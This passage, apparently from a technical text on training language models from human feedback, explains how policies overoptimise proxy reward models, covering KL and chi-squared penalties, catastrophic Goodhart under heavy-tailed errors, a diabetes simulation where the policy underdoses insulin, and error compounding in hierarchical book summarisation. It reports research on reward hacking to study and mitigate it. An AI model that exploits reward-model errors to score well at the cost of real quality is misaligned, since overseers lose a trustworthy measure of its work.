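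### The case for the penalty, and a test of it

The labelled responses often come from the reference policy, so a policy that stays close to it will mostly write the kinds of response that labellers compared. Limiting the KL divergence also limits how common a rare type of response can become. If the divergence is at most one nat, a type that the reference policy writes once in a million responses can make up at most about 9.5% of the trained policy's responses. The penalty only requires running the reference model once on each sampled response, with no new labels and no estimate of where the reward model is wrong.

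In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a chat model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the gold reward. The starting policy had a gold reward of 16.37. After training with no KL penalty, the median over five runs was 9.16, while the best KL penalty they tried gave 16.81. This is good evidence that some restraint is necessary, but it does not show that the penalty is better than stopping the unpenalised run earlier.

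Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size under several penalties, and plotting gold reward against the policy's divergence. The penalty made no measurable difference to the gold reward at a given divergence. It affected gold reward only by making it level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have.

The penalty did raise the *proxy* reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The extra proxy reward may come from the reward model's errors. The researchers left the penalty out of their other experiments because of the wider gap.

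They also warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, discourages large moves away from a *recent* version of the policy, which indirectly slows the drift from the initial one. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why. So the experiment doesn't show that training without any restraint is safe, or that the penalty would be equally unhelpful with another algorithm. If the penalty amounts to early stopping, developers still need some measure of gold reward to know when to stop.

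### Equal divergence does not mean equal optimisation

The divergence of best-of-n sampling follows from a short calculation. Rank the reference policy's possible responses by proxy score, and let u be the share of responses that score below a given one. For a random response, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n · u^(n−1), which is also the factor by which selection multiplies that response's probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor:

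log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

because E[log u] is −1/n for the best of n. The result is 1.4 nats at n = 10, 3.6 nats at n = 100 and 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. (The calculation assumes that no two responses have the same score, and ties make the divergence smaller.)

The formula depends only on n, so best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats whether the scores match human judgement perfectly or were assigned to responses arbitrarily.

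Best-of-n sampling can make a type of response at most n times as likely, so best-of-1,000 sampling can raise a one-in-a-million type to at most about 0.1%. Reinforcement learning has no such cap. With the same KL divergence of 5.9 nats, it could raise that type to about 48% if the policy changed only how often that type appears.

Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence between the reinforcement learning policy and the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step modifies the policy the previous step produced. Best-of-n sampling stays near the initial policy, and its divergence grows only with log n. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reached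 a higher peak in gold reward.

### Rare responses and heavy-tailed errors

Because KL divergence is an average, a drastic change in a small share of responses hardly affects it. Suppose again that the reference policy writes some type of response once in a million times, and that training raises its share while leaving the relative probabilities of all other responses alone. The divergence is then:

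| New share of the rare type | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 6.2 |

In the second row, the type has become 10,000 times as common. A service that answers a million prompts a day would go from one such response a day to 10,000. For the 1% row, the calculation is

0.01 · log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99 / 0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082

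This matters mainly if the reward model sometimes gives enormous scores, because a 1% share can then add a lot to the average reward. Kwa and colleagues worked out when such scores make the KL penalty fail.

Their result depends on whether the proxy reward is *heavy-tailed* under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, which means that for every t > 0, e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows. If the reward is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, there are policies with an average proxy reward as high as we like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as we like.

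The proof builds such a policy by taking every response that scores above a threshold t and raising their combined share to 1/t. Since these responses score more than t, this adds about one point or more to the average reward, whatever t is. The cost depends on how rare the responses were to begin with. The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is e^(−t):

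| Threshold t | New share | Cost with the heavy tail (nats) | Cost with the light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

The first row of the heavy-tailed column is the earlier example, where a score above 100 has a probability of one in a million. With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with ever less divergence by choosing rarer and more extreme responses. Raising β does not prevent this, because the divergence required goes to zero. With the light tail, it stays at about one nat.

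If the gold reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference policy has almost the same gold reward, so the enormous proxy reward must come from error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". Their theorem shows only that such policies exist, and they say that what training finds depends on how it proceeds. They think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow.

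They also prove a more encouraging result. If the error and the gold reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then the best policy's gold reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. Under these conditions a *weaker* penalty is better. The condition that fails in practice is probably independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the error averages zero at every level of quality but is present only for mediocre responses, those with a gold reward between −1 and 1. The highest proxy scores then nearly all belong to mediocre responses, so stricter selection stops improving quality. (The paper gives the limiting gold reward as 0. It works out at 1, which does not affect the point.)

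Scores from real reward models seem to have light tails, although the evidence is limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, but the larger model's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

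If those findings hold for other reward models, heavy tails do not explain the falling gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to dependence between error and quality, so that pushing towards high error also activates features people dislike. The KL penalty has no term that would detect this.

A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed case by bounding the reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a type of response that makes up 1% of outputs can add at most 0.01 to the average reward. But clipping rewards can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose clipped rewards would give it no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

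### Chi-squared penalties

One alternative is to penalise the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. The chi-squared divergence of the policy from the reference policy is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − 1

with the average taken over the policy's responses. (Some papers include a factor of ½.) When a response goes from 50% to 90%, the KL divergence is 0.37 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.64, so the two measures are fairly close. When a response goes from one in a million to 1%, KL divergence is 0.08 and chi-squared divergence is about 100.

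The larger number, the chi-squared divergence, better indicates how well the reward model's test results apply to a changed policy. The factor for policy change in the coverage coefficient described earlier equals the square root of 1 + χ². Raising a one-in-a-million response to 1% multiplies the upper bound on the reward model's average error by about 10, although the KL divergence barely changes. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue for chi-squared penalties on this basis in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, because the divergence measures how far a reward model's accuracy on the reference policy's responses carries over to another policy.

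In the five-caveat example with β at 0.2, replacing the logarithm in the penalty with the plain ratio reduces the best policy's share of five-caveat answers from 96% to 0.6%. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a KL penalty lets a response's probability grow by a factor of up to roughly exp(R/β). Huang, Zhan and colleagues combine the KL penalty with the plain-ratio penalty, which lowers the limit to roughly 1 + R/β.

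χ²-preference optimisation is a small change to direct preference optimisation. It replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. The resulting policy is provably nearly as good as any policy whose responses the labelled data cover well. Methods with only a KL penalty can need enough data to cover *every* policy the training might consider.

The guarantee assumes that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the language model can represent the ideal policy. The bound on the error grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The best β depends on quantities that are unknown in advance, and the paper says it is unclear how to choose it from data. A chi-squared penalty also restricts good responses as much as bad ones. If people really preferred answers with five caveats, the policy in the example would still write them only 0.6% of the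 time.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that all methods that hold a policy near a reference also suppress useful improvement. Their method drops the explicit KL penalty and minimises the policy's worst-case regret over a range of reward functions close to the learned one. Regret here means the policy's shortfall against the best policy for the same reward function. In practice, this adds a bonus for high-scoring responses that the policy still rarely writes, which discourages the policy from relying on a single response.

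Their method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, against 1.20 for proximal policy optimisation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt, reached 1.27. A more pessimistic method that maximised the worst-case reward reached only 0.79, so too much caution can reduce the gold reward more than overoptimisation does. These are peak values, and a developer without access to the gold reward would not know when training had reached its peak.

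### Penalties on visited states

The penalties so far compare what two policies do in the same situation. In a task with many steps, small differences in action can add up and take a policy into situations that the reference policy would rarely encounter. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward counts the cost of insulin, so the trained policy tends to give slightly less at each step. Its actions stay close to the reference policy's, but the patients' blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

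They propose to penalise the difference between the policies' *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. They first assume that the proxy and gold rewards have a correlation of r in the situations the reference policy encounters. If we measure each reward in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

gold gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

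where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, gold reward must have improved if proxy reward has risen by more than 0.6 standard deviations. The bound can be checked during training, which the KL penalty's limit on divergence does not offer. It does not promise that a policy with a positive bound exists. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

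Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in several environments. The table gives the median gold reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method (higher is better, and the glucose figures are in thousands):

| Training | Chat model | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no further training | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
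| Chi-squared on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL on states and actions | same as on actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | same as on actions | −47.6 |

For glucose control, penalties on actions alone gave no improvement over the reference policy, while penalties on states and actions came close to the −43.4 achieved by training on the gold reward itself. The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered far less. For the chat model, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13 points, but this is weak evidence because the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. Chi-squared also worked over a wider range of penalty weights, which may be more useful to a developer who cannot measure gold reward.

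The two kinds of penalty coincide for the chat model because each episode ends after one response. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as developers train language models on multi-turn conversations or tool use. Penalising states is harder to implement because nobody can calculate the divergence between occupancy measures directly. The researchers estimated it from the output of a second network, which they trained alongside the policy to distinguish the states one policy reaches from those the other reaches.

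### Which policy to measure from

All these penalties depend on the choice of reference policy. A penalty is most likely to keep responses near the labelled data when the reference policy wrote the labelled responses. If developers collect comparisons of responses from newer policies but still measure divergence from the original supervised model, the penalty may keep the policy away from the most recently labelled responses.

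When Wu and colleagues trained their book-summarisation model over several rounds, they tried starting reinforcement learning from the previous round's policy and measuring the KL penalty from that policy too. The policy lost variety, and at one point it strongly favoured summaries that began "[X] reflects". They went back to using the most recent supervised model as both the starting point and the reference for the penalty, and wrote that the matter needed further investigation.

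The formula for the best policy suggests how the choice of reference could contribute to this. If the reward model stays the same, training a second time with the first round's policy as the reference applies the exponential factor twice, which has the same effect as halving β. The second round's penalty does not count the drift from the first. In the five-caveat example with β at 0.5, the first round would raise the share of five-caveat answers from 0.1% to 5%, and the second would raise it to 75%. But Wu and colleagues changed the starting point and the reference together and did not report a controlled comparison, so we cannot tell from their experience which change mattered more.

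### Drift that a response-level penalty does not measure

The usual penalty compares responses given a prompt. A language model also assigns a probability to the prompt itself, as it does to any text, and training can change that probability because the same parameters produce both. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured this change in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*. They compared the probabilities a model gives to possible prompts, which they call its query distribution, during training with those from before reinforcement learning began.

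In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with GRPO on about 8,500 mathematics problems, with a KL penalty on the responses. The response-level divergence stayed nearly flat while the divergence of the query distribution kept rising. In a comparison of methods, the divergence was 0.06 for responses and 0.97 for queries. The training problems stayed the same throughout, and only the probability the model assigned to them changed, so this is not input shift in the sense used here.

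Zhou and colleagues then replaced the response penalty with one on the query distribution. The query divergence fell to 0.004, while the response divergence rose only to 0.10. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, average accuracy at sampling temperatures up to 1.0 rose from 69% to 81%. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Their full method, which also gives more weight to problems that are typical under the original model, raised average accuracy across six benchmarks and a wider range of temperatures from 27% to 34%. When they removed every KL penalty, training did not converge.

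The accuracy gains suggest that the drift is worth controlling, but the paper treats the link between a stable query distribution and better generalisation as a working assumption. The researchers estimated the query divergence on the fixed training problems, not on text sampled from the model, so the figure of 0.97 approximates the divergence they define. The rewards came from checking answers automatically, and all the models were from the Qwen family. Whether the same drift occurs under a reward model trained on human comparisons remains to be tested.

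## When a model's outputs become its own inputs: the book-summarisation study

In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the training problems stayed the same while the model changed. In the book study by Wu and colleagues, the problems changed too (input shift), because after the first stage the model summarised text it had written itself.

The researchers chose books because judging a summary of a book takes people so long. Labellers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the study's smaller tasks took. They could have covered at most 2,000 whole books in the time they took to produce about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons. The model, a version of GPT-3, could also take in only 2,048 tokens at once, and the training books averaged over 100,000 words.

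### One book as a tree of tasks

A fixed program divides up the work. If a text is short enough, the program asks the model to summarise it. If not, the program cuts the text into chunks, preferably at chapter boundaries or other breaks, gets a summary of each chunk, and asks the model to summarise those summaries. The result is a tree of tasks. A task's *height* is the length of the longest path from it down to a leaf, so leaves have height 0. An average book produces a tree like this:

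| Height | Number of tasks | Text to summarise | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 200 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| 1 | about 20 | 10 to 13 height-0 summaries, joined together | 192 tokens |
| 2 | about 3 | up to 8 height-1 summaries | 384 tokens |
| 3 | 1 | the height-2 summaries | 384 tokens |

The number of tasks at height 2 comes from dividing 20 by 8 and rounding up to three. A few books also need a task at height 4 or above. With three summaries to join, the final task has at most 1,152 tokens to summarise. These represent a book of about 120,000 tokens, and none come directly from it.

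OpenAI's demonstration page shows a smaller tree for the play *Romeo and Juliet*, and Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the word counts. The model reduced 25,433 words to 72 summaries totalling 5,809 words, then to 7 summaries totalling 692 words, and finally to a single summary of 116 words. Each stage shortened the text by a factor of between four and nine, for an overall factor of about 220.

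### Two routes back into the model

The model's outputs become its inputs in two ways. First, each summary becomes part of the text that the model must summarise in the parent task.

The second runs sideways, between tasks at the same distance from the top of the tree, which usually have the same height. A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to summarise without knowing who the characters are, so the program puts summaries of earlier parts of the book before it. Wu and colleagues call these summaries the *previous context*. The program includes as many as fit and drops the earliest first.

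The sideways route carries the most text at the bottom of the tree. A leaf task uses about 600 tokens for its passage and reserves 128 for its summary, which leaves room for about ten earlier summaries of the maximum length. A height-1 task that joins 13 full-length summaries has room for at most one earlier summary.

In every leaf task except the first, the model therefore reads model-written text as well as the book. An error can also persist for more than ten passages. If the first summary confuses two characters, the model may repeat the confusion in the second, and can then copy it from there into later summaries even after the program has dropped the first.

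### Why every round of training recreates the shift

Labellers cannot judge a height-1 summary without the height-0 summaries it is based on, so the researchers first used an existing model, usually their best, to write these. A labeller then either summarised them or compared two summaries of them written by the model in training.

Training on these labels produces a new model, which writes different leaf summaries from the old one. When the new model summarises a whole book, its height-1 tasks contain its own leaf summaries, but it learned from labels for inputs that the old model wrote. Another round of labelling can use the new model's summaries, but training on those labels changes the model again. Wu and colleagues conclude that when the model runs the full procedure after a round of training, the inputs to tasks above the leaves always fall outside the earlier training distributions.

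That conclusion is about whether a mismatch exists, not how large it is. If a round of training barely changes the summaries, the new inputs will be close to the old ones. The researchers also trained on all their past data in each round, so the model had seen inputs from several earlier versions.

Using one model for every height contributes to the problem, because training on height-1 tasks can also change the leaf summaries. With separate models, a developer could finish training the leaf model, freeze it, and then train the height-1 model on exactly the leaf summaries it would later receive. Wu and colleagues tried separate models for heights 0 and 1 early on, but a single model worked better.

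The reward model has the same problem, because it learned from comparisons on the older inputs. At height 1 it may have to score an unfamiliar kind of summary of an unfamiliar kind of input, so that output shift and input shift occur together.

The KL penalty doesn't include the change in inputs, even when that change is large. Suppose the reference policy wrote the training trees, and the trained policy diverges from it by 5 nats on each leaf summary. These divergences add up, so an input made of ten such summaries has diverged by 50 nats, but the penalty for the task that uses this input includes none of that. Small changes added up in a similar way in Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin simulation. A large divergence does not show that the new inputs are *harder*, however, because improvements in the leaf summaries would also add to it.

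### Which inputs were fresh during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs inputs as well, and here the study partly avoided old ones. As training moved from the start of each book to the whole tree, the researchers used three arrangements:

| Phase | Tasks trained in sequence | Inputs from the current policy | Inputs written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First leaves | the opening 10 to 13 leaves | earlier leaf summaries | none |
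| First subtree | the same leaves, then the height-1 task above them | earlier leaf summaries, and the text of the height-1 task | none |
| Full tree | a group of neighbouring tasks, then their parent | the text of the parent task | summaries from below the group and from earlier in the book |

In the first two phases, the policy read summaries it had just written, by both routes. It could do this because training began at the start of the book, so no other part of the tree had to exist first.

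In the full-tree phase, the program picked tasks at random from anywhere in the tree. Writing a fresh tree for each task would have meant summarising much of a book every time, so the researchers used trees that the initial model had written before reinforcement learning began, and sometimes trees from older models. For example, the policy might write three height-2 summaries and then a final summary based on them. The final task used the summaries the policy had just written, but the three height-2 tasks used height-1 summaries from an earlier model. If the first three tasks were leaves, which summarise the book's own text, only their context from earlier in the book was old.

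Wu and colleagues ask whether generating whole trees during training would work better, and whether each training episode should cover more of the tree. Longer episodes would give the policy inputs more like those it gets when summarising a real book. But the same amount of computing would cover fewer trees, and the reward model would have to score summaries of inputs less like those in its training comparisons. Fresh inputs during reinforcement learning help the policy but not the reward model, which needs fresh labels.

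### Unfamiliar inputs, lost information and noisy labels

Summaries may get worse towards the top of the tree for three different reasons, and only the first is distributional shift.

The first problem is that the model reads inputs unlike those it trained on. A later experiment suggests how much damage this might do. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) had versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash read scientific papers in up to 25 chunks of 500 tokens. After each chunk, the model rewrote a running summary of at most 500 tokens, using only its previous summary and the new chunk. This resembles the sideways route in the book study, without the tree.

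One version learned by imitating summaries that another model had prepared in advance. When it had to work from its own summaries, the papers supported only 75% of the claims in its final summary and contradicted 12%. The papers supported 98% of the untrained model's claims and between 97% and 98% of those made by models trained with reinforcement learning. Jeong and colleagues attribute the low figure to *exposure bias*, the mismatch between the text a model reads in training and the text it generates. This explanation is plausible, but the imitating model differed from the others in both its training method and its inputs. In a second test on chat conversations, the same kind of training made almost no difference, with 84% of claims supported both with and without it.

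The second reason is that summaries leave out or distort information. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance. Wu and colleagues' model was given only a short passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. This sentence would not look unusual in the input to a higher-level task. Even a policy trained entirely on its own summaries could not work out that he wanted to dance, unless another summary mentioned it or the model already knew the novel.

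Information can be lost even when the model summarises every passage correctly. For example, growing resentment between two characters may show only in small details, each too minor to include in the summary of its passage. The model then writes the final summary without any evidence of a theme that a reader of the book would consider central.

Jeong and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of loss can be large. They tested each final summary by having another model answer multiple-choice questions from it, with a deduction for wrong answers. The untrained summariser scored 31% when its summaries were limited to 500 tokens and 64% when the limit was 2,000. The model was the same in both cases, so most of this gain probably came from having room to keep more information.

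The third reason is that the labels become less reliable. Wu and colleagues asked labellers to rate the coherence of the inputs to higher tasks, and found that labellers agreed with each other less when they rated the inputs less coherent. The paper gives no figures. Some of the disagreement may come from confusing books, whose summaries would be hard to compare anyway, but the effect on training would be the same.

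In the Bradley-Terry model, if labellers choose the better of two summaries 80% of the time, the best-fitting difference in scores is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If confusing inputs reduce this to 65%, the difference falls to 0.62. The best policy depends on the score divided by the KL penalty coefficient β, so the noise affects the choice between these two summaries as much as more than doubling β would. Performance on higher tasks would then improve less for the same β, even if the policy and the reward model were perfectly familiar with the inputs.

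### Judging a summary against its direct input

Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model was given to summarise, not against the part of the book that this text represented. For example, they judged a height-2 summary against a few height-1 summaries. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), presents this as a main advantage of the method, because people can evaluate a summary without reading the book.

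It also lets errors pass upwards. Suppose the leaf summary from *Pride and Prejudice*, which wrongly reports a marriage proposal instead of a dance, goes into a height-1 task. By the labellers' standard, a height-1 summary that mentions the proposal is accurate because it matches the input, while one that corrects it to a dance would seem mistaken. Labellers would therefore favour the summary that repeated the error. The model might be able to make such a correction, because it remembered some books from its original training. When the researchers changed the characters' names in a Harry Potter book, it still turned "you-know-who" back into Voldemort.

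A labeller at the leaf might not catch the error either, since the short passage didn't make clear what the man was asking for. The mistake could then reach the final summary even if every labeller followed the instructions.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred to treat the lower-level summaries as an aid and let the labellers and the model check the original text when necessary. The reward for the final summary would then have measured how well it described the book. They decided against this because their models could not read enough text at once and because it would have complicated the software and the labellers' work.

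Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried something similar with Llama 3.1 models, which they prompted to summarise books and court documents in the same kind of tree. They gave the higher tasks sentences from the source as well as the summaries. For one novel, they checked the claims in the final summaries by hand and found that 73% were correct, compared with 59% for ordinary merging. Only 49% were correct when source sentences replaced the summaries, perhaps because disconnected extracts are hard to follow.

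One novel is very little evidence, and the automatic measures gave mixed results. Across 194 books, adding source sentences raised the larger model's score for agreement with expert summaries from 42.2 to 45.6, but slightly lowered one of the two measures that compared summaries with the books. The models had also not been trained on particular trees that their inputs could shift away from, so any improvement is evidence about lost information, not input shift.

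Ou and Lapata say that repeated merging can amplify a model's fabrications. Their check of one novel does not show this, because a summary written in a single pass had almost the same share of correct claims (60%) as one written by ordinary merging. But the single-pass model cut off any text beyond its limit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of merging.

In the book study, rewards and labels were both local to each task. Wu and colleagues treated each task as a separate episode and passed no reward between tasks. The model therefore got no reward for writing a leaf summary that made the parent task easier, which removes the direct form of the incentive that concerned Krueger and colleagues. But it also got no reward for using some of the summary's 128 tokens on a clue that becomes important only ten chapters later.

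Jeong and colleagues credited earlier summaries with later rewards, reduced by 10% per step, so a reward ten steps later counted for 35% of its value. Their full method scored 66% on the questions. A version that learned from the summaries with the best immediate scores reached 29%, no better than the untrained model. This supports rewarding summaries for their later usefulness, but the second version also used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, so the two differed in more than how they counted rewards.

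### The evidence for the shift in the book study

Wu and colleagues state that the shift is more severe later in the book and especially higher in the tree, though they say they did not systematically measure its severity. The claim fits the tree's structure, since later and higher tasks depend on more of the model's own text, but the paper includes no experiment that tests it.

To evaluate complete summaries, the researchers had two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and just over 15% received a 5. Full-book summaries received significantly lower ratings than any of the individual tasks in the tree.

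This drop could occur without any distributional shift. Suppose 90% of the statements in every summary are faithful to its direct input, and the model makes errors independently at each level. A statement in the final summary has been through four rounds of summarising, so the chance that all four were faithful is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Labellers who saw only the direct inputs would find 90% of the statements accurate at every level. Labellers who had read the book would find far more errors in the same final summary. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to errors that accumulate through the tree.

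They also observed that additional rounds of training at height 0 generally led to better-rated summaries at height 1. They mention this alongside the shift, but it has at least two other explanations. Better leaf summaries give the model clearer text to work from at height 1. The same model also does both tasks, which have the same format, so practice on leaves may make it better at summarising in general.

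More training on leaves could make the leaf summaries either more or less familiar to the model. They might become more like the coherent text it already handles well, but they might also become less like the inputs in any height-1 labels collected earlier. If the shift did grow, the ratings rose anyway because the benefits of better leaf summaries and more practice outweighed the harm.

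## Whether the shift grows with the depth of a task

Wu and colleagues reported that the shift was more severe higher in the tree, but they did not measure it. Deep tasks could fail more often for two reasons. The first is that a longer task gives the model more chances to make a mistake, even if every input is familiar and the error rate stays at one step in a hundred. The second is input shift, which would raise the error rate *per step* because the model is reading its own earlier output.

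Success rates on whole tasks cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose one model makes a mistake on 1% of steps throughout a 100-step task, while another's error rate rises steadily from 0.5% to 1.5%. Both finish without a mistake about 37% of the time. A researcher has to score each step separately to tell them apart.

### When the error rate stays constant

If a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened in the other steps, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is p^t. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and solving for t gives the *horizon*, the longest task the model can complete at that rate:

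H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula before testing where it breaks down. It gives these horizons, in steps:

| Accuracy per step | 50% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% therefore doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time, though a test of single steps would show a gain of only half a percentage point. For a user who needs 90% reliability, the horizon is less than a sixth of the 50% horizon.

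The formula assumes that a single mistake ruins the task and that the model never corrects itself. It also counts only steps taken in sequence, and summarising a book in a tree keeps that number low. A statement in the final summary of an average book passed through about four rounds of summarising, and a book ten times as long would need only about one more round. An agent that works through a long task step by step doesn't have this advantage, because every step adds to the count.

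### How one mistake can lead to many

The classic argument for a rising error rate comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. The recordings cover only situations the expert encountered, but the learner's own actions can lead it into different ones, which is input shift. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

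*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) explains the idea with a car in a video game. A learner trained on a person's driving has examples mostly from the middle of the road. Eventually it steers slightly wrong, and the screen no longer looks like most of its training data. This makes another mistake more likely. That mistake takes the car nearer the edge, where the learner has almost no examples, and it often drives off the road.

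When researchers tried this, the learner left the road three or four times per lap. Its error on held-out examples was close to its error on the training examples, so it had not just memorised the recordings, and adding more recorded driving did not solve the problem. The failures almost disappeared when a teacher also labelled the situations the learner itself had reached (a method called DAgger), even though the total number of labelled examples was the same. This is good evidence that the failures came from which situations the data covered.

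Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the earlier result in a simple form. Let ε be the learner's probability of a mistake in the situations the expert reaches, and let each of T steps cost between 0 and 1. Then

cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

One factor of T counts the chances to make a first mistake. The other counts the steps that the first mistake can spoil. Take a driver who has a 0.1% chance of leaving the road at each step and, having left it, gets every later step wrong. Compare this driver with one who makes mistakes equally often but always recovers by the next step. Their expected numbers of wrong steps are:

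| Steps, T | Never recovers | Recovers at once | Upper bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 0.4 | 160 |

For the driver who never recovers, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. This growth must eventually slow down, because a driver can't get more than T steps wrong in a task of T steps. The drivers differ only in what happens after a mistake, so we can't predict the number of wrong steps in a long task from the error rate on familiar inputs alone.

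Ross and Bagnell's quadratic result is a worst case. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of uTε, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. But ε in this bound is the error rate in the situations the *learner* reaches, which a developer who has only measured errors on the expert's data does not know.

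Bagnell suggests reading T as an *effective* horizon, meaning how long one mistake can keep affecting later steps. A long conversation of unrelated questions may have a short effective horizon. A chain of summaries can have a long one if an early summary confuses two characters and each later summary repeats the mistake.

### When longer tasks do not need more demonstrations

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that under certain conditions the length of the task does not matter. For many years, researchers had taken the quadratic bound to mean that recorded demonstrations work poorly for long tasks.

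They analyse a learner that maximises the probability of the expert's recorded actions, which is also how developers train a supervised language model on human-written responses. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most about

R · log(N) / n

where n is the number of complete demonstrations, N is the number of policies the learner could choose from, and R is the largest possible total reward for the task. (The formula leaves out a constant factor and a small allowance for an unlucky sample.) The number of steps does not appear in it.

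This does not contradict the T²ε bound, because a longer demonstration also contains more examples to learn from. Suppose that, after a fixed number of demonstrations, a learner has a 2% chance of departing from the expert somewhere in the task. Its error rate per step is roughly 0.02% if the task has 100 steps, and 0.002% if it has 1,000. The error rate per step falls as the task gets longer, which cancels one factor of T in the quadratic bound. If the whole task is worth at most one point, the other factor cancels too, since a 2% chance of a mistake lowers the expected score by at most 0.02 points however long the task is.

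The conditions matter a great deal for language models:

- **Total reward must stay bounded.** If every step can earn a point, R equals T, and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the task.
- **The steps must share parameters.** A learner with a separate policy for each step has more to learn in a longer task, so log(N) grows with T. Language models meet this condition, because the same parameters produce every token.
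- **The learner must be able to copy the expert exactly.** Bagnell calls this kind of assumption generally far too strict. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car whose sensors do not perceive what a human driver sees, so that it cannot match the driver's actions in every situation.
- **The expert should be consistent.** Two people summarise the same passage differently, and so may one person on two different days. For experts like these, the guarantee can improve only with the square root of the number of demonstrations.

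Foster and colleagues also ran experiments, in which the learner's shortfall stayed flat as tasks got longer for Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and for the Atari game Beamrider. The shortfall rose with length when a language model had to produce strings of correctly nested brackets, although they describe this result in the paper's introduction as largely independent of length. The bracket task is the closest of the three to writing text, so the experiments give only weak support for expecting language models to avoid the problem.

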